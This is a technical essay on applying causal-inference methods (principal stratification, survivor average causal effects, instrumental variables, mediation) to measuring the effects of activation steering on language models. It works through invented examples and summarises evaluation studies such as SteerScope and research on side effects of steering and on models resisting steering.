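If a researcher counts broken text as a failure, the success rate in the example falls from 50% to 42%. This rate measures how often the model gives an answer that is both coherent and truthful, which is often what a developer needs to know before deploying a vector. It doesn't show whether steering makes the model more truthful, because the entire drop comes from answers that became unreadable.

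Counting broken text as a failure also treats it as being as bad as a fluent falsehood, although broken text may mislead nobody. Suppose a truthful answer is worth 1, a false one 0 and a broken one $v$. The steered average is then $0.42 + 0.40v$, which equals the unsteered average of 0.50 when $v = 0.2$. A developer who values a broken answer at more than 0.2 would prefer the steered model.

Rubin objects to scoring death as zero for a similar reason. Doing so mixes facts with value judgements, and patients differ in how they weigh a poor quality of life against death. If the four groups in the table were the same size, zeros for death would make the average effect $(200 + 600 - 800 + 0)/4 = 0$. The treatment would seem to do nothing, although it leaves the overall survival rate unchanged and improves quality of life in the only group where quality of life has a value both with and without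 treatment.

Another option is to limit the multiplier. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of steering between English and Chinese, reports the best performance "among nondegenerate interventions". This result shows what steering can achieve without ruining the text, but it applies to a gentler intervention than the one that caused the problem.

Comparing only coherent answers introduces little selection bias when steering makes few answers incoherent. If half of the unsteered answers are truthful and steering breaks the answers to 2% of the prompts, the unsteered truthfulness rate on the remaining 98% must lie between 49% and 51%, so selection can distort the comparison by only about one percentage point. If steering breaks 40% of the answers, that rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%.

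Some researchers instead combine several scores into one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a formula from an earlier benchmark called AxBench. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for whether it expresses the target concept ($C$), whether it is relevant to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

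$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

and it is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A response rated 2 for the concept but 1 for relevance and fluency scores 1.2. The formula suits the question of which multiplier gives the best compromise, provided we accept the trade-off that it builds in.

The combined score is less suitable for counting damage because it gives zero both to gibberish and to a good, fluent answer that doesn't mention the concept. If steering turns such an answer into gibberish, the score doesn't change. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the combined score mainly to choose each method's strength and measuring damage separately.

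| Approach | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare always-coherent prompts | 70% → 70% | Does steering change truthfulness where both answers make sense? |
| Count broken text as failure | 50% → 42% | How often is an answer both coherent and truthful? |
| Combine scores | Depends on the formula | Which setting is best under a chosen trade-off? |
| Limit the multiplier | Requires new runs | What can steering achieve without breaking the text? |

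### How much damage steering does in practice

Yang and colleagues released the evaluation suite SteerScope in October 2026. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. Most were meant to make the model bring one of 500 concepts into its answers to ordinary instructions. They measured damage with eleven scores, covering relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and wrongful refusals.

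For each score, they subtracted the steered result from the unsteered one, reversed the sign where lower is better, and divided by the range of the scale. The composite side effect is the average of these eleven figures, so 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale's range.

The researchers mainly compared the steering methods with a simple baseline, a short instruction about the concept that another language model wrote and the researchers put before the user's question. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt without doing more damage. The method A-PSR, which adjusts the strength of a learned vector at each token, raised concept expression by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger, out of a possible 2. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. Methods with adjustable strength generally did more damage as they expressed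 the concept more strongly.

The result could depend on giving the eleven scores equal weight, so the researchers recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When they drew the weights uniformly, at least one steering method beat the prompt on both counts in fewer than 0.2% of the draws. When most of the weight fell on a few scores, this happened in 11% of the draws for the smaller model and 8% for the larger.

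Fluency losses varied widely between methods. The following results are for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2. DiffMean adds the difference between two average activations, much as CAA does, and HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector from a description of the concept.

| Method | Gain in concept expression, English | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, four other languages |
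|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

For most methods, including these four, concept gains changed little in the other languages, but fluency fell further there for 9 of 13 methods. A researcher who checked only for the concept would have missed this additional loss of fluency.

These averages do not determine the strata. DiffMean's fluency loss of 0.26 could mean that 13% of responses fell from fluent to incomprehensible, or that 26% became slightly awkward and none became unreadable. Yang and colleagues used the same prompts with and without steering, so they could cross-tabulate coherence in the two runs. But they sampled most responses at a temperature of 1.0, so a single pair of responses would not establish a prompt's stratum.

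Some outcomes do not need an analysis of survivors. The judge of concept expression was told to ignore grammar and coherence, so broken text has a score too. SteerScope measures truthfulness by comparing the logits of two prepared answers, so that score always exists as well. But the comparison shows only which answer gets the higher logit, not whether the text the steered model writes is true. The right answer could get the higher logit even at a strength where the model can no longer write a sentence.

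### How trials estimate strata that nobody can observe

In a trial, nobody can observe how a patient would have done under the treatment they didn't receive. Suppose our researcher had the same limit and could run each prompt only once. The researcher takes a very large set of prompts like those in the example and steers the model on a random half. All of the unsteered answers are coherent, and 50% of them are truthful. Of the steered answers, 60% are coherent, and 70% of those are truthful.

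The coherent steered answers must all come from always-coherent prompts, because no prompt produces incoherent text without steering. The steered truthfulness of always-coherent prompts is therefore 70%. To calculate the SACE, the researcher also needs their unsteered truthfulness. They make up 60% of the unsteered half, but the researcher can't tell them apart from the 40% that steering would have made incoherent.

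If some unsteered answers were broken too, the coherent steered answers might include repaired ones. The researcher could rule this out by assuming monotonicity, which here means that steering never repairs broken text. Li, Allore and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials*, made a corresponding assumption, that the sensors never cause a death, when they reanalysed a trial of home safety sensors with 1,189 participants in England. Under this assumption, anyone who survived without sensors is an always-survivor, and anyone who died with them is a never-survivor. Survivors with sensors and people who died without them are still mixtures of two strata. The trial had found no average effect on quality of life, but the reanalysis suggested that some subgroups of always-survivors benefited.

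Under monotonicity alone, the SACE in the steering example could be anywhere from −13 to +53 points, because the share of always-coherent prompts with truthful unsteered answers is unknown. That share is 17% if all the prompts that steering would break had truthful unsteered answers, and 83% if none did.

To get a single estimate, statisticians often add principal ignorability, the assumption used in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016). It means that among units with the same recorded characteristics, the stratum carries no further information about the potential outcomes. With no recorded characteristics, this would repeat the original mistake by assuming that the always-coherent prompts have the same unsteered truthfulness as the other prompts, 50%, and the estimated effect would be +20 points.

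Suppose the researcher had also recorded how hard each question was.

| Questions | Share | Coherent when steered | Truthful when unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The share that stays coherent is the principal score, the probability of belonging to the stratum given what the researcher has recorded. Weighting the unsteered answers by it gives

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9\times 0.9 \;+\; 0.5\times 0.3\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.9 \;+\; 0.5\times 0.3} = \frac{0.42}{0.60} = 70\%,$$

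and the estimated effect is correctly zero. This works only because, among questions of equal difficulty, the prompts that steering breaks are no less truthful than the others. The data from such an experiment cannot test that assumption.

### What the sensitivity bounds add

*Beyond principal ignorability* presents a way to calculate how wrong the estimate could be if a hidden characteristic such as difficulty were left out. The user specifies two ratios. One, $R_S$, is how many times more common some value of the hidden characteristic can be in the target stratum than in the stratum mixed with it. The other, $R_Y$, is how many times higher the average outcome can be at one value of the characteristic than at another. Together they give a bounding factor,

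$$B = \frac{R_S R_Y}{R_S + R_Y - 1},$$

which limits how many times more truthful one stratum can be than the other. If $\mu$ is the unsteered truthfulness of the always-coherent prompts, the broken ones have at least $\mu/B$. The two strata together average 50%, so

$$0.6\,\mu + 0.4\,\frac{\mu}{B} \le 0.5, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mu \le \frac{0.5}{0.6 + 0.4/B}.$$

The same reasoning applied to the untruthful answers gives a lower limit. If both ratios are at most 2, then $B$ is 1.33, $\mu$ lies between 44% and 56%, and the SACE is between +14 and +26 points. The effect could be zero only if $B$ were at least 3.5. If the two ratios were equal, each would have to be about 6.5, a threshold the paper calls a principal E-value.

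In the example, easy questions make up 75% of the always-coherent prompts and 12.5% of the broken ones, a ratio of 6. Unsteered answers to easy questions are truthful 9 times as often as those to hard questions. These ratios give a $B$ of 3.9 and a SACE between −1 and +41 points. This range includes the true value, but a researcher who thought ratios above 2 were implausible would have calculated a narrower range that excluded it.

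When $B$ is 1, the method reproduces the estimate under principal ignorability. As $B$ grows, the bounds approach the worst-case range. The method can also do without monotonicity. For this it uses an odds ratio,

$$\theta = \frac{P(\text{always coherent})\,P(\text{never coherent})}{P(\text{broken})\,P(\text{repaired})},$$

which describes how strongly coherence in one run goes with coherence in the other. An infinite $\theta$ corresponds to monotonicity, and a $\theta$ of 1 means that coherence in the two runs is independent. No trial can estimate $\theta$, because no patient shows both values, so the user has to try a range.

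### What paired runs make unnecessary

If the model's output is repeatable, the researcher can run each prompt with and without steering and record both values of $M$, along with the value of $Y$ for each coherent output. The two values of $M$ give the prompt's stratum. The researcher can therefore count the repaired prompts instead of assuming monotonicity, and doesn't need principal ignorability, the bounding factor or $\theta$ to infer which coherent answers belong to which stratum.

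Even with paired runs, a researcher must decide what counts as coherent. On a three-point fluency scale, they might accept only the top rating or also the middle one, and the choice changes which prompts are always coherent. Human judges may also disagree. In AxBench, five people rated 30 steered texts, and the correlation was only 0.57 between raters and 0.58 between the automatic judge and the people. A careful study would calculate the SACE at both cut-offs.

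Errors in judging coherence put prompts in the wrong stratum. In the example, a judge that accepted a tenth of the broken answers as coherent would add 4 prompts to the 60. If a second judge marked those 4 steered answers as untruthful, the estimated effect would be about −1 point instead of zero.

The trial methods become useful again when a researcher has only one run of each conversation, either steered or unsteered. A company might have logs from an experiment in which some users talked to a steered model and others to an unsteered one. Its engineers could rerun each opening message both ways, but not the rest of the conversation, because the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies. When text is sampled, coherence can also vary between runs of the same prompt, and strata defined by single runs then depend on how the randomness in the steered and unsteered runs is coupled.

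### Can anyone act on a stratum?

Some statisticians doubt that principal strata are real enough to be useful. In *Imagine a Can Opener*, Dawid and Didelez (2012) compare the method to an old joke about a mathematician who, stranded with only tinned tuna, imagines a can opener. They argue that nobody can determine a patient's stratum, and that there may be no stratum if the patient's reactions are partly random. They accept the method only in the rare case where measurable facts about a unit, known before treatment, completely determine the intermediate variable.

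A language model with repeatable output is such a case, because the researcher has access to everything that determines whether an answer will be coherent. Dawid and Didelez's objection is a good reason for caution in using strata with patients, but little reason to avoid them in a steering experiment with greedy decoding.

They also object that a doctor choosing a treatment cannot tell which patients are always-survivors. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that this unknown group may be small or even empty, in which case it would be unclear how its average effect should inform any decision.

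A developer is in a better position than a doctor, because generating a broken answer does no harm until someone sends it to the user. The system can write a steered answer, check whether it is coherent, and send the unsteered answer if it isn't. Provided that every unsteered answer is coherent, the resulting change in the success rate is

$$P(\text{always coherent}) \times \mathrm{SACE}.$$

In the example, the system would send 60 steered answers, 42 of them truthful, and 40 unsteered answers, 8 of them truthful. That makes 50 truthful answers, the same as without steering. If steering had raised truthfulness on the always-coherent prompts by 10 points, the system would have gained 6 points overall. A developer can therefore use the SACE to predict the benefit of adopting this policy, which requires generating some second answers and a reliable check for coherence.

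Piccininni and Stensrud instead prefer the conditional separable effect. They imagine splitting a treatment into a part that affects the outcome and a part that affects survival, then ask what the first part would do alone. In their surgery example, this is the effect of the same operation with a safer anaesthetic. A steering researcher could try to build a safer version of a steering method. For instance, if large additions break the text because they change the length of the activation vectors, a method that only rotates the vectors might avoid the damage. Spherical Steering, which Yang and colleagues tested, is one such method. This experiment would show whether the damage is avoidable, whereas the SACE describes the effect of the existing steering vector.

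### Pearl's critique and the case for mediation

Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, a paper whose subtitle asks whether the method is "a goal or a tool", distinguishes four uses of strata:

- to classify units by how they respond;
- to help bound or approximate an effect on the whole population;
- to answer a question that is really about one stratum, as when patients die before researchers can measure the outcome;
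- to restrict every question about an intermediate variable to effects within strata.

Pearl accepts the first three and rejects the last, because a framework should serve research questions, not alter them. In a reply appended to the paper, he says that all but one of the applications he had read seemed to make this mistake. *Commentary on "principal stratification - A goal or a tool?"* draws on HIV vaccine research to reply that some effects within strata are of scientific interest, such as a vaccine's effect on what happens after infection.

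Pearl's main example of the trap is mediation. Rubin had proposed studying a treatment's direct effect only in units where the treatment does not change the intermediate variable. Pearl points out that this excludes every unit that the treatment affects both directly and through the intermediate variable. For instance, a grandfather's income would have a direct effect on a child's education only in families where the income had not affected the father's education.

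Mediation analysis is an obvious alternative to principal stratification for language models, because researchers can control the intermediate variable $M$. Frangakis and Rubin avoided asking what would happen if someone set $M$ to a chosen value, because the studies they considered did not control $M$ directly. An interpretability researcher can control it with activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one run into another. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) treats patching as another name for causal mediation analysis.

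Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use mediation to decide which parts of a model to steer. They collect contrasting inputs and long responses, such as verse and prose, measure how strongly each attention head or other component mediates the difference, and steer the strongest mediators. In tests of refusal, sycophancy and writing style on three models, steering a small set of heads worked better when they chose the heads this way than when they used probes, which only detect correlations.

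An invented version of the verse example shows how the two approaches differ. Let $Z$ be an instruction to write in verse, $M$ be whether a certain attention head is active, and $Y$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how verse-like the response is. Without the instruction, the head is inactive. With it, the head is active on 80 of 100 prompts (economists would call these compliers) and inactive on the other 20. Suppose an active head adds 0.5 to the score, and the instruction adds 0.2 through other parts of the model.

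| Approach | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation, direct effect | Instruction on or off, with the head held inactive | 0.2 |
| Mediation, indirect effect | Head as it would be with or without the instruction, with the instruction off | 0.4 |
| Stratum where the head becomes active | Instruction on or off | 0.7 |
| Stratum where the head stays inactive | Instruction on or off | 0.2 |

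The total effect is 0.6 in both analyses: $0.2 + 0.4$ for mediation, and $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2$ for the strata. Only mediation separates the head's contribution from everything else the instruction does, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues need to know that contribution when they choose heads. If the instruction activated the head on all 100 prompts, the stratum where it stays inactive would be empty, so the strata could not give a direct effect. Mediation would still give 0.2 for the direct effect and 0.5 for the head.

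Principal stratification is the better approach for coherence. To measure a direct effect of steering on truthfulness, a researcher would have to hold coherence fixed by turning each broken steered answer into a coherent one. A researcher can copy an attention head's activations from another run, but gibberish has no single coherent version. One rewrite might be true and another false, so the result would depend on the rewriting. Comparing answers within the always-coherent stratum avoids this problem because it uses only text that the model wrote.

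A steering project may need both analyses in turn. Mediation can identify heads that carry a concept, but a head that carries it well may also carry information the model needs to write clearly. After choosing the heads, the researcher still has to run the steered model, count the prompts in each stratum, and compare the steered and unsteered answers on prompts where both are coherent.

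## Local treatment effects when steering moves an internal state

The intermediate variable $M$ can also be a state inside the model, rather than a property of its text such as coherence. Researchers often steer to change an internal state, such as whether the model represents a user's false claim as false, and expect that state to change the answer. A probe can estimate the state from the activations. Running the model with and without steering then shows how steering changes $M$ and the answer $Y$, but it does not directly show how much $M$ changes $Y$.

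We can't find out by comparing prompts where $M$ is 1 with prompts where it is 0, because a model probably recognises false claims more often on easy subjects, where it would answer better anyway. Economists face the same problem when they study how military service affects earnings, since men who serve differ from other men in many ways. The Vietnam-era draft lottery helped them solve it. The lottery assigned numbers at random, and men with low numbers were more likely to serve. Economists call a variable like the lottery number an instrument. In a steering experiment, the instrument would be $Z$, which records whether steering is on.

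### Four assumptions

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that an instrument can identify the average effect of $M$ on $Y$ among compliers, the units whose $M$ moves from 0 to 1 when $Z$ does. They called this the local average treatment effect (LATE). Angrist, Imbens and Rubin examined the assumptions in more detail in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, a 1993 working paper published in a journal in 1996. Stating these assumptions requires potential outcomes with two arguments, where $Y_i(z,m)$ is the outcome of unit $i$ when $Z=z$ and $M=m$.

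| Assumption | Meaning | In a steering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment | $Z$ is unrelated to the units' potential outcomes | Holds under random assignment, and in paired runs because every prompt gets both values of $Z$ |
| Relevance | $Z$ changes $M$ on average | The researcher can measure this |
| Exclusion restriction | $Y_i(1,m) = Y_i(0,m)$ for both values of $m$ | The vector must not affect the answer except through $M$ |
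| Monotonicity | No unit's $M$ moves from 1 to 0 | Paired runs reveal any violations |

Random assignment does not guarantee the exclusion restriction. In the lecture slides *Canonical Research Designs IV*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) points out that a man with a low lottery number might stay in school or flee to Canada to avoid the draft. Either choice could affect his later outcomes, so the lottery number could influence them other than through military service.

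### The ratio, stratum by stratum

All four assumptions hold in the following invented example. Each of 100 prompts contains a false claim by the user. $M$ is 1 if the model recognises internally that the claim is false, and $Y$ is 1 if its answer corrects the user. The names of the strata come from trials in which patients may or may not take a treatment.

| Stratum | $M(0)$ | $M(1)$ | Prompts | Correct unsteered | Correct steered |
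|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 0 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Always-takers | 1 | 1 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Never-takers | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| **All prompts** | **30 of 100** | **80 of 100** | **100** | **41** | **71** |

The average effect of steering on $Y$ is the sum of the effects in the strata, each weighted by the stratum's share of prompts, $\pi$. Write $\Delta$ for a stratum's average change in $Y$:

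$$\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0 = \pi_{\text{complier}}\,\Delta_{\text{complier}} + \pi_{\text{always}}\,\Delta_{\text{always}} + \pi_{\text{never}}\,\Delta_{\text{never}}.$$

Steering does not change $M$ for always-takers or never-takers. By the exclusion restriction it therefore cannot change their answers, and the last two terms are zero. The effect of steering on $M$ is simpler still. Only compliers change, and each changes by 1, so $\bar M_1 - \bar M_0 = \pi_{\text{complier}}$. Dividing one effect by the other leaves the compliers' average:

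$$\mathrm{LATE} = \frac{\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0}{\bar M_1 - \bar M_0} = \frac{0.71 - 0.41}{0.80 - 0.30} = 0.60.$$

A researcher could calculate this ratio without knowing which prompts are compliers, which makes the method useful in trials. If there were defiers, their effects would enter the numerator with the opposite sign, and the ratio could be misleading. The ratio is also unreliable when steering barely moves $M$. With only 2 compliers among 100 prompts, a single answer that changed by accident would shift the ratio by 0.5.

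### What paired runs add

If the output is repeatable, the researcher can identify the 50 compliers directly from paired runs and calculate their average effect without using the ratio or assuming monotonicity. Their correct answers rise from 10 to 40, an average change of 0.60.

But 0.60 is the effect of *steering* on those 50 prompts. For a complier, it splits into two parts:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{\big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big]}_{\text{steering, with } M \text{ held at } 1} + \underbrace{\big[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\big]}_{M \text{ alone, without steering}}.$$

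The 0.60 is the effect of $M$ only under the exclusion restriction, which sets the first part to zero. We observe $Y(1,1)$ in the steered run and $Y(0,0)$ in the unsteered run, but neither run gives us $Y(0,1)$, the answer the unsteered model would give if someone switched on its recognition of the false claim and changed nothing else.

Suppose the vector also makes the model more willing to contradict people. Recognition alone would have raised the compliers' correct answers from 10 to 25, and the greater willingness to contradict accounts for the other 15. The effect of $M$ is then 0.30, half of what the researcher would report, although the table is unchanged. The researcher could not detect the mistake by collecting more paired runs of the same kind.

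### Checking the prompts whose state does not move

The exclusion restriction implies that if steering leaves $M$ unchanged on a prompt, it should leave $Y$ unchanged too. Researchers can test this by counting how many answers change among the prompts where $M$ did not, and comparing that number with how many change in an unsteered rerun.

The invented verse example from the discussion of mediation fails the check, because the score rose by 0.2 even on the 20 of 100 prompts where the attention head stayed inactive. Goldsmith-Pinkham gives a formula for the resulting error, which comes from Angrist, Imbens and Rubin's analysis:

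$$\text{ratio} = \Delta_{\text{complier}} + \Delta_{\text{noncomplier}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{noncomplier}}}{\pi_{\text{complier}}}.$$

Here the ratio gives $0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$, while the head itself adds only 0.5. The compliers' average of 0.7 is closer to the truth, because the ratio also adds the changes in the other 20 prompts to the compliers' effect. Paired runs therefore reduce the error when exclusion fails, but they don't remove it.

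Subtracting the noncompliers' change from the compliers' change corrects the estimate if the instruction has the same direct effect on every prompt. The verse example assumes this, so the subtraction gives the right answer, $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. The direct effect may differ across real prompts, and we cannot tell from two runs whether it does.

Passing the check gives no evidence about compliers, because it tests only noncompliers. In the blunter-model example, the answers on all 50 noncomplier prompts stayed the same. The model was already correcting the user on most of the always-taker prompts, and on the never-taker prompts it detected no error to correct. The added bluntness changed answers only on the complier prompts, where steering had also made the model detect the mistake. A very strong vector may move $M$ on every prompt, which would leave no noncompliers to check.

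### Vectors that move many behaviours

The best evidence on whether steering vectors have a single effect comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built a vector for each of 67 behaviours, including conciseness, initiative and refusal, and tested the vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed their target behaviour, and Ong, Sim and colleagues studied the side effects of these vectors. For each prompt they generated 20 responses at five steering strengths, and a separate language model rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

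Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for clear policy explanations raised the initiative rating by 1.09 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this control covered just six cases with one random seed. If this result holds more widely, the side effects are specific to vectors that carry meaning, and random-vector controls will not reveal them.

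Side effects do not necessarily violate the exclusion restriction. In the same model, a vector for minimal answers lowered the rating for giving examples by 0.92 points, as expected, since a minimal answer has no room for them. If $M$ is brevity, the missing examples may be part of how $M$ affects $Y$. The restriction fails when the vector changes something that affects $Y$ and that brevity did not cause.

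Geneticists have to make the same distinction when they use genes as instruments. They can use a gene variant that raises cholesterol to estimate cholesterol's effect on heart disease only if the variant doesn't also affect the disease through an unrelated biological pathway. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, describe such effects through other pathways, called horizontal pleiotropy, as widespread. They note that researchers can generally test only relevance, one of the three core assumptions about an instrument.

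Steering vectors may have a shared pathway of this kind. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, running mostly from elaborate answers to terse ones, explained about 64% of the variation in their matrix of effects. In unsteered text, the main pattern among the same behaviours explained only 9–10%. Many vectors for quite different behaviours therefore also make a model's answers terser or more elaborate, which alone could change $Y$ if $Y$ is a rating of helpfulness. Controlling for length would not be enough, since response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

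A researcher also cannot ensure exclusion by choosing a vector at right angles to the vectors for other behaviours. Even the best variant of cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

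Ong and colleagues had more success with a forecast that uses only unsteered text. They fitted a linear map $W$ from the activations at the steered layer to those a few layers later, and trained a probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour $j$ at the later layer. The forecast for the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is $r_j \cdot W v_i$. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. This could help a researcher choose which other pathways to measure, but it couldn't establish that there are no others. Also, a language model rated the behaviours, and its rankings closely matched one human rater's on only four of the fifteen they checked.

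### When the probe reads the vector itself

So far $M$ has stood for a real state of the model, but in practice it is usually the output of a probe. Suppose the probe computes a score $r\cdot h$ from the activations $h$ and sets $M$ to 1 when the score is above zero. At the steered layer, adding $\alpha v$ raises the score by the same amount, $\alpha\, r\cdot v$, on every prompt. If that amount is 3, every prompt with an unsteered score between −3 and 0 is a complier, and no prompt is a defier. Relevance and monotonicity therefore follow from the arithmetic, and would hold even if the vector had no effect on any later layer.

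Moving the probe to a later layer only partly solves this. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the vector is still there $k$ layers later, and the change in the score is

$$r\cdot(\tilde h_{L+k} - h_{L+k}) = \alpha\, r\cdot v + r\cdot(\text{change in what the layers in between add}).$$

The researcher knows $r$, $\alpha$ and $v$, so they can easily subtract the first term and see whether the model's own computation responded. A response wouldn't prove that the state affects the answer, since a model may not use what a probe can read, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns. If the model doesn't use the state, the true effect of $M$ is zero, but the ratio will still be positive if the vector changes both the reading and the answers.

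*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes a stricter test of whether an edit has changed a state. The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activations at the written bit to represent the opposite value, without changing the text. If later layers use those activations as the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited value.

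In their main model, it did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is much stronger evidence than a probe reading, because an edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have produced results that followed the rules of the task.

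They also steered the model with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Under the first set of rules, steering produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation space that held the state. If $M$ is the edited state, most of the vector acted on something other than $M$. Shih and colleagues could not rule out that later layers converted this effect into the same state, but the success rate alone would not have revealed that the vector lay mostly outside that part of the space.

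A second experiment used ordinary language tasks. A Llama model translated English to Spanish, and a Qwen model changed verbs to the past tense. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The researchers disrupted the task by shuffling the answers among the examples, then tried several ways to restore the right answer. Each score below is the improvement from one method as a share of the improvement from copying activations from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

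| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activations from the unshuffled prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Add the function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 1% | 2% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore did not work by recreating the activations the model would have had at that layer on a good prompt. Even if we could trust the exclusion restriction here, the LATE would describe the effect of pushing $M$ far outside its usual range, and small natural differences in $M$ might have no effect.

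In Qwen, a function vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, restored at least as much of the right answer as the vector for the correct task. Both vectors may switch on some shared state, such as attention to the examples. If they don't, the correct task's vector succeeded for reasons that had little to do with the state it was supposed to represent. In Llama, vectors of the same length in other directions had little effect or a negative one. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, so it is unclear which pattern is more common.

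A researcher who can edit a state as precisely as in the move-tracking task does not need an instrument. The edit directly supplies the missing outcome $Y(0,1)$ for every prompt where $M$ would otherwise be 0, including never-takers. Most steering experiments lack such a precise edit, so their results support a more modest claim, that steering changed the answers by a certain amount on the prompts where the probe's reading changed.

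### Resistance as noncompliance

Some models return to the original topic while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards unrelated concepts. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards positions of the human body, began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation.

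A judge model scored each attempt out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, while the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The true recovery rate may be higher than 3.8%, because the count excludes responses that drifted back without an explicit restart.

These responses can be called noncompliers, like patients who don't take their pills, only if noncompliance means that some later state, such as the topic the model is pursuing, does not follow the vector. The model cannot block the vector itself, which enters its activations at every token. A response's stratum therefore depends on when the researcher measures the later state. The body-positions answer had complied halfway through but no longer did by the end.

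If $M$ is the topic at the end, the response also illustrates a failure of the exclusion restriction, because steering changed the answer without changing the final topic. The second attempt scored 75, whereas the models' unsteered answers averaged 88 to 92, and it contained an odd reference to Snell's law, a formula from optics.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested what triggers the restarts. They turned steering off, gave the same model the opening of an off-topic response, and let it continue. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, while the steered model did so in 2–3% in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and the restarts can be explained without assuming that the model detects the vector.

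In a long answer, the words the model has already written affect its later internal states, so part of $Y$ comes before part of $M$. The chain from $Z$ to $M$ to $Y$ therefore makes sense only if the researcher measures $M$ at a fixed point before the model writes the part of the answer that counts as the outcome.

It is less clear why the model stays on topic after a restart. An experiment compared steered continuations of 447 recovered responses, scoring only their relevance. Continuations with no earlier text averaged 8.7. Those that followed an on-topic passage of matching length from an unsteered run averaged 30.4, while the text that naturally followed a correction averaged 54.5. Recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism that counteracts the vector.

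A system prompt can also turn some compliers into noncompliers without any change to the steering vector. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off-topic.

### Amounts, thresholds and multipliers

Most internal states come in degrees, so a researcher who wants a yes-or-no $M$ has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a state can be at level 1, 2 or 3, and all prompts start at level 1. The chance of a right answer is 20% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 80% at level 3. Steering affects the answer only by changing the level.

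| Change in level | Prompts | Right unsteered | Right steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 60 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 to 3 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| **All prompts** | **100** | **20** | **50** |

If $M$ means "level 2 or higher", all 100 prompts are compliers and the ratio is $0.30/1 = 0.30$. If $M$ means "level 3", only 40 are compliers and the ratio is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$, although the average change among those 40 is 0.60. With the second definition, the other 60 prompts also fail the check for exclusion, because their answers improved while $M$ stayed at 0. The vector has no side effects in this example, so the violation arises because the cut-off hides a change in the state.

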